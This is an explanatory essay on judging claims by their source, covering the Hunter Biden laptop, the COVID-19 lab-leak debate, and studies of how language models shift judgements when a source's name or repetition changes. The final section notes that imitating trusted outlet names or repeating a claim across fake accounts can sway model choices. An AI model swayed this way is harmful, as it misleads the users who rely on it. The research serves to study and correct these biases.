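The files support some claims about those deals and not others. According to a Washington Post report quoted in emptywheel's *What that Report Purportedly Authenticating the “Hunter Biden” “Laptop” Really Said* (2022), verified emails provide information about a deal in which a Chinese energy company paid Hunter Biden nearly $5 million. Republicans emphasized another email about a Chinese deal more, which included the line "10 held by H for the big guy?" The newspaper's experts couldn't authenticate their copy of that email. One recipient, Tony Bobulinski, confirmed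 to reporters that it was real and that "the big guy" was Joe Biden. The man who wrote it told the Wall Street Journal that Joe Biden was not involved.

Even a perfect signature couldn't resolve that disagreement, because it is about what the words meant and what happened afterwards. CBS News reported that by November 2022, two years of scrutiny had produced no direct evidence from the laptop that Joe Biden had benefited from his son's business. In the Burisma email, an adviser thanked Hunter Biden for a chance to meet his father. That is some evidence that they met, though the campaign denied it at the time, but it doesn't show that Joe Biden did anything for the company.

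People who dismissed the emails in October 2020 because of Giuliani were wrong about thousands of them. It was also a mistake to accept the emails and treat Joe Biden's corruption as proved, because that interpretation came from Giuliani's side and no forensic test had addressed it.

### Evidence that did not depend on the promoter

The true claims were separated from the false ones by evidence that the promoter had not supplied and could not have arranged. Goebbels had no influence over when Polish prisoners stopped writing home. Giuliani didn't have Google's signing keys or Apple's backups. The KGB, which had planted a letter in an Indian newspaper, could not change the fact that blood drawn in 1959 contained HIV.

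Such evidence may take years to arrive, and the best available answer can change in the meantime. The rule would have returned "false" in each of the following cases, when a better answer was available. In May 1943, a well-informed official could say that the Soviets had probably killed the officers. In 1986, a scientist could say that nobody had produced evidence of an engineered virus and that the early African cases were evidence against one. In October 2020, a reporter without the files could say only that one email had passed a test, that most of the emails were unchecked, and that Giuliani should hand over a copy.

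The Soviet government had lied about Katyn for almost fifty years, and Russian intelligence had inherited the KGB's record of deception, so anyone who applied the rule strictly would also have disbelieved Moscow's confessions in 1990 and 1992. Those confessions were credible because they damaged the governments that made them and agreed with evidence that other people had already collected.

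## The laboratory-origin hypothesis for COVID-19

Later evidence settled the main facts about Katyn, AIDS and the laptop, but no comparable evidence has settled where COVID-19 came from. The first known cluster of cases appeared in December 2019 in Wuhan, a Chinese city whose markets sold live wild animals. The city also has the Wuhan Institute of Virology, one of the world's leading centres for research on bat coronaviruses. The virus, SARS-CoV-2, may have passed from an animal to a person, as earlier coronaviruses did, or it may have escaped during research.

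Serious scientists disagree about whether the virus came from a laboratory. Politicians looking for someone to blame for the pandemic also promoted the laboratory hypothesis, often claiming far more than they knew. In 2020 many journalists and some scientists dismissed it, partly because of who was promoting it.

### Three versions of a leak

People use "lab leak" for several different claims. One is that a researcher caught a natural virus while sampling bats or handling the samples. Another is that researchers had altered the virus before it escaped. The most extreme is that somebody released it on purpose, usually as a weapon. Salzberg (2021) pointed out in *Maybe both sides are right* that a virus can leak from a laboratory without anyone having engineered it.

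The World Health Organization's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025), written by SAGO, a group of outside scientists who advise the organization on new pathogens, found no scientific evidence that favoured deliberate manipulation over natural mutation. The group couldn't judge whether a laboratory accident had happened, because China hadn't supplied the laboratories' staff health and safety records. Every US intelligence agency had concluded by 2023 that nobody developed the virus as a weapon.

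The distinction matters because much of the early evidence was about whether the virus was engineered. Suppose, with invented figures, that a scientist in early 2020 gives an animal origin 60%, the escape of a natural virus 20% and the escape of an engineered virus 20%. She then finds no sign of tampering in the genome, a result she considers a tenth as likely for an engineered virus as for a natural one. The three weights become 60, 20 and 2, out of 82. The probability of an engineered virus falls to about 2%, but the probability that a natural virus escaped rises to 24%. A colleague who combines both escapes under "lab leak" would lower its probability from 40% to 27%, and might tell a reporter that the genome had refuted it.

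### Senator Cotton and the bioweapon

On January 30, 2020, Tom Cotton, a Republican senator from Arkansas, told a Senate committee that nobody knew where the virus had started. It could have come from a market, a farm or a food company, he said, and he noted that Wuhan had a laboratory that worked with the world's deadliest pathogens. He doubted the Chinese government's claim that a market was the source because a study in The Lancet, a medical journal, had found that 13 of the first 41 patients had no link to the market.

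On February 16 Cotton said on Fox News that there was no evidence the disease had come from the laboratory, but that China's dishonesty made it necessary to ask whether it had. The next day The New York Times and The Washington Post accused him of repeating a "fringe theory", according to an article in Tablet magazine that is hostile to both newspapers.

Tablet shows how different versions of the hypothesis were confused with each other. On January 29 the Post quoted Richard Ebright, a chemical biologist at Rutgers University, who saw no indication in the genome that the virus was engineered. The quotation followed a passage about an accident in weapons research. A few days later Ebright tweeted that the virus may have leaked from a laboratory. These statements are consistent, but a reader of the article could easily have thought that he rejected any laboratory origin.

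On February 9, CBS interviewer Margaret Brennan told China's ambassador that Cotton had suggested the virus might come from China's biological warfare programme. Politico repeated this the same day with Brennan as its source, so both reports relied on her description of Cotton's words.

Tablet is right that Cotton never claimed the virus was connected with weapons, but he did mention the possibility. On Twitter on February 16 he listed four hypotheses: a natural origin, which he thought most likely; an accident in ordinary research; an accident with an engineered weapon; and a deliberate release, which he thought very unlikely. So reporters didn't invent the connection, but they separated the hypotheses less carefully than he did. More than a year later the Post corrected its article, removing the words "debunked" and "conspiracy theory".

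### Officials who claimed to have proof

The Trump administration gave people a much better reason for distrust. On April 30, 2020, President Trump said he had seen evidence that convinced him the virus came from a Chinese laboratory, but that he wasn't allowed to describe it. On May 3, his Secretary of State, Mike Pompeo, spoke of "enormous evidence". Talking Points Memo's *A Bit of Earlier Context on Lab Leak Discourse* draws on later reporting by Politico to argue that no such evidence existed. By then, American intelligence had found only that a leak was possible. The circumstantial evidence that led some officials to think a leak was likely arrived after Trump and Pompeo had spoken.

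A document that the government declassified in June 2026 fits this account. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Document Index* (2026) lists it as an assessment by Lawrence Livermore, a US national laboratory, dated May 27, 2020, more than three weeks after Pompeo's remark. According to The Statesman's *Tulsi Gabbard releases declassified COVID-19 files alleging Fauci shaped virus-origin assessments*, the assessment found that conditions in Wuhan would have allowed an accidental release of a modified coronavirus, but gave laboratory and natural origins equal weight.

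So people were right to doubt Trump and Pompeo's claims of secret proof. The public had only their word for it, and both men had a motive to blame China, since the administration was under heavy criticism for its handling of the pandemic. But the doubt should have been limited to whether the proof existed, because their exaggeration had no bearing on what had happened in Wuhan.

Not every journalist dismissed what Cotton and Pompeo said about a leak. An article on the progressive news site Common Dreams (2021) complains that several reports in 2020 had repeated it uncritically. Vanity Fair wrote in June 2021 that for most of the past year people had treated the idea of a leak as "morally out-of-bounds". Respectful Insolence's *The lab leak hypothesis is becoming conspiracy theory* (2021), a post on a medical blog, disputes this and describes the magazine's article as old information made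 to look new.

### Reasons that concerned the virus

The most influential scientific case against a laboratory origin was "The Proximal Origin of SARS-CoV-2", which Kristian Andersen, Andrew Rambaut and three colleagues published in Nature Medicine in March 2020. Their first argument was about the part of the virus that attaches to human cells. It attaches well, but computer models of the time predicted that it wouldn't do so especially well, so someone designing a virus with those models would probably have chosen a different sequence.

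They next argued that engineers usually start from a virus they already know how to grow and alter, called a backbone, and that SARS-CoV-2 didn't match any published one. They also pointed out that a coronavirus found in pangolins had a very similar attachment region, so such a region could evolve naturally. Finally, they thought certain features of SARS-CoV-2 were unlikely to have evolved in laboratory cell cultures, because those features looked like adaptations to an immune system, which cell cultures lack.

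A reader can assess this evidence about the virus, including its limits, without knowing anything about Trump. The backbone argument holds only if the Wuhan laboratory had no suitable unpublished virus. More importantly, none of these arguments is strong evidence against the escape of an unmodified natural virus, because its genome would be the same if a market trader had caught it. "The Proximal Origin of SARS-CoV-2" nevertheless concluded that no laboratory scenario was plausible.

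Their private messages, which congressional investigators published in 2023, suggest one reason for that breadth. On February 2, 2020, Rambaut wrote that there would be an uproar if anyone serious accused China of even an accidental release. He proposed saying that, without evidence of engineering, they couldn't tell an escape from natural evolution and so were content to attribute the virus to natural processes. Andersen agreed, though he regretted that politics had entered the science. He later told Congress that new data, including data on the pangolin viruses, had changed his mind, and that this is how science should work.

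*Breaking Trust*, a 2026 review of American health officials' communication during the pandemic, blames Anthony Fauci, then the government's best-known infectious disease expert, for publicly promoting one explanation after other scientists had told him about a possible laboratory origin. That criticism is about candour and doesn't show that any of the paper's arguments is wrong. Four of the paper's authors repeated their conclusion in *COVID conspiracy theories are making it harder to prevent the next pandemic* (Holmes, Rambaut and colleagues, 2025), which argues that research since 2020 points to an infected animal at Wuhan's Huanan market.

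### Reasons that concerned the people

Some people have acknowledged that they or their colleagues were influenced by who was promoting the hypothesis. Alina Chan, a biologist who has argued for investigating a laboratory origin, told NBC News in June 2021 that scientists had been afraid of being associated with Trump and becoming a tool for racists, so they had not publicly called for an investigation. The same month, David Folkenflik, who covers the media for National Public Radio, said that the press had dismissed and ridiculed the hypothesis because its "source" was Trump.

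Tablet objects that the dates don't fit, because newspapers dismissed the idea in February 2020, when Trump was still praising China. That disproves Folkenflik's explanation for the first articles, but the theory's association with its supporters could still have played a part. The New York Times article of February 17 reported that Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, had helped the theory gain an audience.

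The plainest statement of the association argument comes from a July 2021 opinion article in Common Dreams, whose author argued that the laboratory theory is "retailed by the same political faction that believes all kinds of preposterous notions", such as the QAnon conspiracy theory or the claim that an Italian satellite changed the 2020 election results. This argument is an example of the association fallacy. Republicans who wanted to blame China had reason to promote the leak theory whether or not a leak had happened, so their enthusiasm is almost no evidence either way (its likelihood ratio is about 1).

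The same article contains better arguments. Its author notes that the Trump administration had nearly a year to produce evidence of a leak and showed the public none. This counts against a leak if American intelligence could have found proof inside China, but only weakly, because a laboratory accident might have left only a few records, all in Chinese hands. The author also responds to the claim that three laboratory workers fell ill early by pointing out that they could have caught the virus in the city like anybody else, and concedes that nobody can rule out a leak.

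Others objected to discussing the idea because of the consequences. Leana Wen, a CNN medical analyst, warned in 2021 that speculation about a leak would increase hatred of Asian people. That may be a good reason to speak carefully, but it isn't evidence about whether the virus escaped from a laboratory.

People who dismissed the hypothesis had motives too. On February 19, 2020, The Lancet published a letter in which 27 scientists condemned "conspiracy theories" that COVID-19 lacked a natural origin. Peter Daszak, who organized the letter, ran EcoHealth Alliance, a non-profit that had passed US research money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology. To be consistent, readers who discounted the leak because Trump gained from it should also have discounted the letter because Daszak gained from it. They would have done better to notice that the letter didn't address whether a natural virus had escaped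 from a laboratory.

### Facebook's rule and its reversal

Facebook wrote the early consensus into its moderation rules. On February 8, 2021, after consulting the World Health Organization and other health bodies, it added the claim that COVID-19 was "man-made or manufactured" to the list of falsehoods it would remove. The rule applied to the claim regardless of who posted it, so Facebook wasn't formally discounting a source. As worded, the rule covered only claims that the virus was engineered, but many users didn't distinguish an engineered virus from an escaped one, and moderators may not have either.

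Facebook dropped the rule on May 26, 2021, citing the continuing investigations. The same day, President Biden told the intelligence agencies to redouble their work on the question. Twelve days earlier, 18 scientists had published a letter in the journal Science calling for a proper investigation. The Wall Street Journal had also reported on sick workers at the Wuhan laboratory.

These events had changed the hypothesis's reputation more than the evidence for it. In *Pro-Kremlin media echo Chinese outlets*, a July 2021 study for the Digital Forensic Research Lab, which tracks disinformation, Hanley found no new evidence behind the revival of interest. If that is right, the evidence had already been too weak in February to justify calling the claim false. A Democratic president and 18 respected scientists had made it safer to admit this. In May 2021, the fact-checking site PolitiFact described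 the change as a shift from an early consensus on natural evolution to unanswered questions.

### Chinese and Russian state media on the other side

Rejecting the laboratory hypothesis because of its promoters overlooks the disreputable sources that have attacked it. Hanley documents a campaign in which China's state broadcaster called the claim of a Wuhan leak American disinformation. Russian outlets repeated the charge, and Chinese media then quoted the Russians. A commentator on Sputnik called the theory a "CIA propaganda prank". The campaign also suggested that the virus might have leaked from Fort Detrick, which the KGB had blamed for AIDS.

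Suppose someone treats both the Trump administration and Chinese state media as fabricators, whose support for a claim has a likelihood ratio of 1/3. Trump's support for a Wuhan leak divides the odds of a leak by three. China's support for the denial divides the odds of the denial by three, which multiplies the odds of a leak by three. If they started with a 30% probability of a leak, they end with 30%. Their estimate changes only if they discount one source and not the other, and the direction depends on which source they discount. They can't lower the probability of both the leak and its denial, because exactly one of the two is true.

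Discounting by source would also count against an animal origin in Wuhan. The Chinese government blamed the Huanan market in January 2020, but by April 2025 its official white paper claimed instead that frozen goods had brought the virus into China from abroad. The World Health Organization's advisers found no new evidence in the paper to review. Their own report favours an animal origin, but their Chinese, Russian and Cambodian colleagues asked not to be listed as authors. Beijing therefore doesn't endorse the market hypothesis either, and because it has changed its position, a person who disbelieves everything it has promoted would have to both doubt and believe in a market origin.

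### Evidence for an animal origin

The case for an animal origin begins with two earlier coronaviruses. The virus behind the 2002 SARS outbreak reached people from animals in the markets and restaurants of southern China, and the MERS virus reaches people from camels. Many of the first known COVID-19 patients had links to the Huanan market, which sold live wild animals. Scientists who analysed genetic material from the market identified several species that could have carried the virus from bats to people. The World Health Organization's advisers concluded that the market had played a significant part in the early spread.

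The outbreak may not have begun at the market. An infected person could have brought the virus into the crowded market, where it then spread. Nobody has found an infected animal from the market, and the closest known bat viruses, from China and Laos, are too distantly related to be the direct source. The advisers want investigators to trace the market's animals back to the farms and traders that supplied them, which nobody has done thoroughly.

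The failure to find an infected animal matters more if investigators were likely to find one. Bannan (2026), a former FBI scientist, argues in *Assessing the Origin of the COVID19 Pandemic Is Still Important* that they should have. Bannan notes that a survey of live animals in Wuhan's markets between 2017 and 2019 found no SARS-related coronaviruses, and that later studies of wild and farmed animals found no close relatives of SARS-CoV-2. But a few infected animals could have been on sale for a few weeks, and the authorities quickly closed and cleaned the market. Tests of other animals would then have found nothing even if the virus came from an animal sold there.

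### Evidence for a laboratory origin

The best-known argument for a laboratory origin is that the outbreak began in a city with a major coronavirus laboratory. Critics reply that laboratories study viruses where those viruses are common. The Common Dreams article compares the Wuhan laboratory with one in Montana's Rocky Mountains that nobody suspects of causing Rocky Mountain spotted fever.

Bannan answers this well by pointing out that Wuhan is more than 1,000 kilometres from the caves in Yunnan where related bat viruses live. When the institute's researchers tested people near those caves for antibodies to such viruses, they used blood donors from Wuhan as the comparison group, because city residents were much less likely to encounter bats. So before the pandemic, the researchers regarded Wuhan as an unlikely place to catch one of these viruses. This makes the coincidence more significant,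 but it doesn't rule out the animal trade, since SARS also broke out in Guangdong, far from the Yunnan caves where scientists later found its closest relatives.

Bannan also compares how the viruses behaved early on. SARS appeared in more than eleven places over several months, and its genome changed considerably as it adapted to people. SARS-CoV-2 appeared in one city, in one dominant form, and changed little at first, so Bannan infers that it was already well adapted to humans. Prior growth in human cells could explain that, but the virus could also have come from an animal and happened to infect humans well.

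The rest of the argument concerns the institute's work. It had collected thousands of bat samples, some containing relatives of SARS-CoV-2. Its researchers altered coronaviruses, and a student's 2017 dissertation described a method of doing so "without leaving any trace", which makes a natural-looking genome weaker evidence of a natural origin. Much of the work was done at biosafety level 2, the second-lowest of four, which Ralph Baric, an American collaborator, considered inadequate for such viruses.

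In 2018 EcoHealth Alliance, the institute and others asked a US defence research agency to fund a project called DEFUSE, in which they proposed to insert furin cleavage sites into SARS-like viruses. A furin cleavage site is a short stretch of the virus's spike protein that a human enzyme can cut, which helps the virus enter cells. SARS-CoV-2 has one in the position they proposed, and no other known SARS-related coronavirus has one at all. The agency rejected the proposal. Daszak told Congress in 2024 that he had never asked whether the institute did the work anyway.

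This is the most suggestive evidence for an engineered virus. Bannan acknowledges that there is no proof the institute made SARS-CoV-2. More distant coronaviruses, including the MERS virus, have furin cleavage sites that evolved naturally. The World Health Organization's advisers found that natural mutation and recombination could explain the genome's features.

The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) weakens the case for a laboratory origin by overstating it. It claims that the virus has a biological characteristic "not found in nature". If this means the cleavage site, the claim is false, whereas Bannan's narrower claim about SARS-related viruses is accurate. The White House also argues that evidence of a natural origin would have surfaced by now if it existed. That assumes a thorough search, which the Chinese government has not allowed. A reader who saw only the White House's version could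 quickly refute it and wrongly conclude that there was no sound argument for a laboratory origin.

*Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, a study from January 2026, found that geographical anomalies and unusual strains recur in outbreaks that began in laboratories. Both are reasons to investigate Wuhan, but how much they should raise belief in a leak depends on how often they also occur in natural outbreaks. The study applied its framework to SARS-CoV-2 and did not conclude that a laboratory caused the pandemic.

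### Where scientists and agencies stood in late 2026

Most scientists who have studied the question favour an animal origin but are not certain of it. In a 2024 survey by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, 168 experts gave a natural origin an average probability of 77% and a research accident 21%. In February 2026, 23 of the 27 original members of the World Health Organization's advisory group repeated in *COVID's origins*, a comment in the journal Nature, that most peer-reviewed evidence supports an animal origin and that nobody can be certain without more data. According to the World Health Organization's *WHO Scientific advisory group issues report on origins of COVID-19*, China has not handed over hundreds of early genetic sequences, details of the animals on sale in Wuhan, or information about its laboratories' work and safety.

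US intelligence agencies disagree about the origin of COVID-19, and they report their confidence separately from their conclusions. Low confidence generally means that the information is scant, questionable or fragmentary. Moderate confidence means that it is plausible and credibly sourced but not corroborated well enough to justify higher confidence.

| Body | Origin it considers more likely | Confidence |
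|---|---|---|
| National Intelligence Council and four agencies | Infected animal | Low (2021) |
| FBI | Laboratory incident | Moderate (2021) |
| Department of Energy | Laboratory incident | Low (2023) |
| CIA | Research-related | Low (2025) |
| One other agency | Undecided (2023) | None given |

The CIA was undecided until January 2025, when it changed its verdict after re-examining existing intelligence. In March 2025, German newspapers reported that Germany's foreign intelligence service had privately estimated in 2020 that the probability of a laboratory accident was 80% to 95%. The World Health Organization's advisers asked the governments of China, Germany and the United States for more information but didn't receive everything they needed.

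Counting agencies is a poor way to settle the matter because they work from overlapping intelligence and the same scientific papers. The conclusions of the three agencies that favour a laboratory origin therefore aren't three independent findings. Their reasons matter more, but these are mostly secret. The FBI and the Department of Energy are known to have reached the same verdict for different reasons, which would be useful evidence if outsiders could check either set.

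On this evidence, an animal origin is more likely, but a laboratory accident is a serious possibility. The claim that the virus was engineered has less support than a laboratory accident in general, since almost all US agencies had concluded by 2023 that it was not genetically engineered. There is no credible evidence of a deliberate release.

### An unfair dismissal is not proof

If reporters rejected the laboratory hypothesis because they disliked Cotton, they would have rejected it just as firmly whether or not the virus had leaked. Their rejection therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, and learning their motive gives no new information about the virus's origin. Many people who learn that journalists dismissed the hypothesis for bad reasons still conclude that it must be true, which is the reverse of the reporters' error.

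The discovery should cancel an earlier mistake. Suppose a reader in January 2020 thought a leak was 30% likely. She then read that experts had ruled it out, treated this as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1/4, and dropped to about 10%. When she learns that the supposed consensus was mostly about engineering and partly about politics, she should return to roughly 30%. To go higher, she needs evidence about the laboratory itself, such as the DEFUSE proposal, rather than about the hypothesis's critics.

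In February 2023, news broke that the Department of Energy had concluded, with low confidence, that the virus came from a laboratory. Online references to the theory rose by 100,000% in 48 hours, according to *COVID-19 conspiracies soar after new classified report on virus origins*, an Associated Press report (Klepper, 2023). In one widely read tweet, a user called masks ineffective and harmful and declared that everything the sceptics had said was true, though the department's finding had nothing to do with masks. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene called the virus a "man made bioweapon from China", a claim every agency had rejected. A follower replied that it came from Ukraine, whose laboratories were by then the subject of another conspiracy theory.

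The US government made the same leap in June 2026, when Tulsi Gabbard's Office of the Director of National Intelligence released 67 documents. The title of the accompanying page, *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID*, states as fact what the agencies still dispute. The office's *Press Releases 2026* (2026) more cautiously describes the research as "widely viewed" as the source of a leak, but a view's popularity is not evidence of where the virus came from.

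*Tulsi Gabbard's Fauci Files Don't Prove What She Says They Prove* (DiResta, 2026) checks Gabbard's accusations against the documents. American money did reach coronavirus research involving the Wuhan institute, but none of the documents identifies a virus from that research that became SARS-CoV-2. Gabbard also accused Fauci of manipulating the agencies' assessments to favour a natural origin. The documents show that he recommended scientists for the agencies to consult, and that officials rejected him as an outside reviewer because he would seem to have a conflict of interest.

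DiResta is a critic of Gabbard, but U.S. Right to Know, which has the opposite leaning, noticed the same gap. The group has sued for records about a possible leak and considers the Livermore assessment important, yet it reports in *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab’s conditions were ripe* that Gabbard's press release went further than the documents appear to support. Even if Fauci had manipulated every assessment, that would be a reason to disregard them, and the virus could still have come from an animal.

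China has withheld information about the market's animals as well as the laboratories, so its secrecy does little to favour either origin. A government hiding a laboratory accident would withhold records, but so might one that feared blame for a dangerous wildlife trade, or one that didn't know the answer and feared what investigators would find. The US intelligence assessment of 2021 judged that China's behaviour partly reflected its own uncertainty.

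American officials are still withholding records too. In November 2026 a retired CIA officer challenged the intelligence office's claim that it couldn't release any more of them, arguing that the reports remained readable after redaction (Kamb, 2026, *Former CIA officer challenges secrecy over COVID origins records*). Those reports might strengthen or weaken the case for a leak, and outsiders can't tell which from the secrecy alone.

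## How language models change their judgement when the named source changes

Some reporters judged the laboratory hypothesis by the politicians who promoted it. Researchers can test whether a language model does something similar by showing it the same text twice and changing only the name of the source. If the answers differ consistently over thousands of trials, the name must be the cause.

How to interpret a change in judgement depends on what the researchers asked the model to do. A model that would rather publish the BBC's article than a blogger's may still accept both as true, and a model that disagrees with an opinion may not be calling any claim false.

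### The same opinion from a person in China

In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025), Germani and Spitale first asked four models for "the right position to hold" on 24 contested topics, from lockdowns to the war in Gaza. The models were OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek's R1, xAI's Grok 2 and Mistral Large. Each model wrote 50 short statements per topic, 4,800 in all.

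Each of the four models then rated its agreement with every statement ten times on a scale from 0 to 1, with different information about the author each time. The prompt either gave no author or attributed the statement to "a person", a person from China, France or the US, an unspecified language model, or one of the four models. With 4,800 statements, this produced 192,000 ratings.

With no author named, average agreement was above 90%, which isn't surprising when models are rating what models wrote. Attributing the statements to "a person from China" lowered the average for all four models. Agreement fell most in R1, made by a Chinese company, dropping about 6 percentage points overall and 24 on the three topics in international relations (Taiwan, Ukraine and Gaza). On those topics, Grok 2's agreement fell by 14 points and o3-mini's by less than 3, while Mistral's drop of 4.5 was small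 enough to be due to chance.

One of the statements about Taiwan, written by Grok 2, argued for recognising the island as a sovereign state. R1 gave it 85% when it was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to "a person from China". R1's reasoning was that a Chinese person would be expected to accept the One-China principle, Beijing's position that Taiwan is part of China, and so shouldn't support independence.

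R1 seems to have rated how well the opinion suited the author. It didn't suggest that the author was lying or misinformed, so this isn't distrust in the usual sense. Germani and Spitale similarly suggest that the models infer what someone of that nationality is expected to think and judge the statement against that. Their explanation also fits an American example, in which Grok 2 gave a statement in favour of universal public healthcare 95% when it was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to "a person from the USA", on the grounds that it didn't match the American system.

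If anything, a careful reader would trust a statement supporting Taiwanese independence more when it comes from a Chinese citizen, who is contradicting their own government, possibly at some risk, and has little reason to be insincere. The Soviet government's admission about Katyn was likewise more credible because it went against the government's own interests.

In the study, naming a Chinese source did not lower agreement on every topic. On Gaza, R1 agreed slightly more with statements attributed to a Chinese author and slightly less with those attributed to an American. On environmental topics, the Chinese label had no visible effect. If the explanation is right, a state broadcaster that repeats its government's line might lose little agreement, because those opinions would be expected of it.

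The ratings are also a poor guide to how models treat facts, because most of the statements were opinions about policy and often had no correct answer. And the label "a person from China" gives the source's nationality but no record of deception.

### Choosing between newspapers

Outlets do have records, and a model may have absorbed their reputations from its training data. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, tested twelve mostly small models from six developers, including GPT-4.1 Mini and versions of Llama, Qwen and Phi. They generated pairs of news articles with equivalent content, put a different outlet's name on each, and told the model to act as a news editor and pick the one with the higher journalistic standards. An outlet's score is the share of its comparisons that it won:

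P(outlet) = comparisons won / comparisons entered

If only the text mattered, every outlet would score about 50%. The scores had a standard deviation of 18 points for GPT-4.1 Mini, so the name often decided the choice, but only 4 points for one of the DeepSeek models. Larger models generally had stronger preferences, and models with strong preferences tended to rank the outlets in a similar order.

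When the researchers removed the articles and asked GPT-4.1 Mini to compare the outlets by name alone, the standard deviation rose to 29. That is about what a perfectly consistent ranking would produce, with each outlet beating every outlet ranked below it. Asking a model to judge an outlet by name can therefore greatly overstate how much the name will affect the model's choices.

Some of the models' preferences were sensible. When the task was to choose research papers for a seminar, the New England Journal of Medicine won 96% of its comparisons on medical papers but only 19% on computer vision. Others depended on how the source's name was written. GPT-4.1 Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time under its full name but only 53% of the time under its handle on X. Khan and colleagues warn that somebody could exploit this by imitating a trusted name.

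Equivalent articles are rare in practice, so the researchers also used real ones. They collected reports on 3,855 events from AllSides, a website that shows left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning coverage of the same story. The model had to choose one of three articles. Depending on the run, the articles had no outlet names, the correct names or swapped names.

Most of the larger models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets more when they could see the outlets' names. Swapping the names noticeably changed the models' choices, and articles from right-leaning outlets did better under the name of a left-leaning or centrist one. Some of the skew was already there when the model saw only titles and text. The smallest models reacted little to the names.

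Another version of the prompt included the line "Do not be swayed by your preconceived notions about certain news sources" and an instruction to check whether the article gave evidence for its claims. These additions made little difference, and sometimes the preference for left-leaning and centrist outlets grew. Instructions worked better in a separate shopping task, where GPT-4.1 Nano chose the cheapest Amazon seller 70% of the time when told to prioritise price, up from 48%. It seems easier to make a model give weight to a stated number, such as a price, than to make it ignore a source's name.

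A preference for some outlets isn't necessarily a mistake, because the prompt asked about journalistic standards and an outlet's record is relevant to those. Khan and colleagues take no position on which preferences are desirable. If a local newspaper and the hostile broadcaster both publish the reservoir results in full, a model that picks the newspaper's article does the newcomer no harm. Picking the newspaper does harm when the broadcaster has evidence that the newspaper lacks. Equivalent articles can't test for that, and the AllSides experiment recorded only which article the model picked, not whether the reader ended up better informed.

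### When repetition beats reputation

*Whose Facts Win?* comes closer to measuring belief. It tests thirteen open-weight models, which anyone can download. Each model is given two tables about an invented person, building or product, and the tables disagree about one detail, such as a date of birth. Training can't have supplied the answer because the subject is invented. The model has to choose between answers A and B, and the researchers record the probability it gives to each.

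They do this once without sources and once with a source named above each table. The preference for A's source is the difference:

preference = P(A | sources named) − P(A | no sources)

Suppose a model gives A a probability of 50% when neither table has a source, and 65% when a government agency is named above A and a social media user above B. The preference for the agency is then 15 percentage points. The researchers averaged this preference over 7,440 pairs of tables, showing each pair in both orders to cancel out any tendency to favour the first table.

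Eleven of the thirteen models preferred government agencies and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. Government agencies ranked highest, followed by newspapers. The models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and social media users with more followers. In the reservoir example, this would give a government agency an advantage over the residents before the model had considered anyone's evidence. Starting with more trust in the agency is reasonable for a date of birth, but less reasonable if the agency is responsible for the pollution.

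The forced choice may exaggerate how much the models believed. Nothing in the tables could show which was right, so the best answer was that nobody could tell. When the researchers offered that option, most models rarely took it. Some larger models took it far more often, and Qwen2.5 32B gave it an average probability of 59% when no sources were named. Most models still ranked the sources in the same order.

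The researchers then set a government agency against social media users, who had ranked lowest, and changed how often the users' version appeared:

- When two users each posted a copy of the same table, the average preference moved 34 points in their favour, and every model now preferred their version to the agency's.
- When the prompt named both users above a single copy, the preference moved by only 6 points, and the models stayed with the agency.
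- When one user's table appeared twice, the preference moved by 30 points, and every model again chose the repeated version.

The number of copies affected the models' judgement far more than the number of people behind them. The models treated a second copy from the same user as strong evidence, even though its likelihood ratio is 1, like that of the second nurse's reading of the same test strip.

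Amplification can therefore raise a model's confidence in a claim as well as lower it. If several hundred fake accounts copy the solvent story, a model could become more confident that the water is contaminated, even though the copies add no evidence. The broadcaster's name might make the same model less confident, although the broadcaster was only reacting to the laboratory report. These two errors would cancel out only by chance.

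Telling the models that "simple repetition of information should not influence your choice" helped, but usually not enough to restore the original preference. The researchers had more success with further training. They made two copies of Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, and froze one as the "teacher". The teacher saw each pair of tables once. The "student" saw the same pair and also a version in which one table appeared twice. Training then reduced this quantity:

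loss = 0.2 × D(teacher, student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher, student with repetition)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another and is 0 when they are identical. The first term keeps the student's ordinary answers close to the teacher's. The second term, which has four times the weight, trains the student to give the same answer when a table is repeated.

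Before training, repeating a table with no named source moved the model's preference 45.9 points away from a government agency. After training, and with a prompt to consider credibility, the same repetition moved it 9.55 points, 79% less. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the agency. It had trained only on newspapers and private individuals, so what it learned carried over to kinds of source it hadn't seen.

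This is promising, but the researchers repaired only one small model, and the repeated tables were identical. Real accounts reword what they copy, which may make repetition harder to recognise. The repair also preserves most of the teacher's preferences, whether or not they are justified, so a model that undervalued the residents before training would probably still do so afterwards.

### Advice from people with something to gain

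A language model that discounts claims by source should at least do so for good reasons, such as the source's motive to mislead. Wu and colleagues tested whether language models do this in three experiments. In the second and third, they used the vigilance model by Oktar and colleagues as their standard.

In the first experiment, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet looked at noisy images of coloured circles and estimated how many more were blue than yellow. They could then revise their estimates after seeing a number from another player, who had an easier version of the task. This number was either advice or the player's own answer, which the model had "spied". Like people, both models moved further towards spied answers than towards advice, because a player has no reason to mislead anyone with a private answer. They also moved further when the game was cooperative. But when asked to reason step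 by step, the models followed both kinds of number more readily, and in most cases far more readily than people did.

The second experiment gave language models the same kind of test Oktar and colleagues had given people, using recommendations for financial products, houses and medical treatments. Each language model rated how much it trusted the recommender and how attractive the recommender's reward was. Wu and colleagues fed those ratings into the rational model to predict how the language model should judge the product, then compared the prediction with the language model's actual judgement.

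A correlation of 1 means that the two rose and fell together perfectly, and 0 means no linear relationship. The four large models without built-in reasoning scored between 0.79 (Gemini 2.0 Flash) and 0.91 (GPT-4o). OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3-mini scored about 0.7. DeepSeek-R1 averaged only 0.33. It scored 0.79 when the recommendation was addressed to the model itself, but −0.14 when it was helping a user who had received one, which is the usual job of a chatbot.

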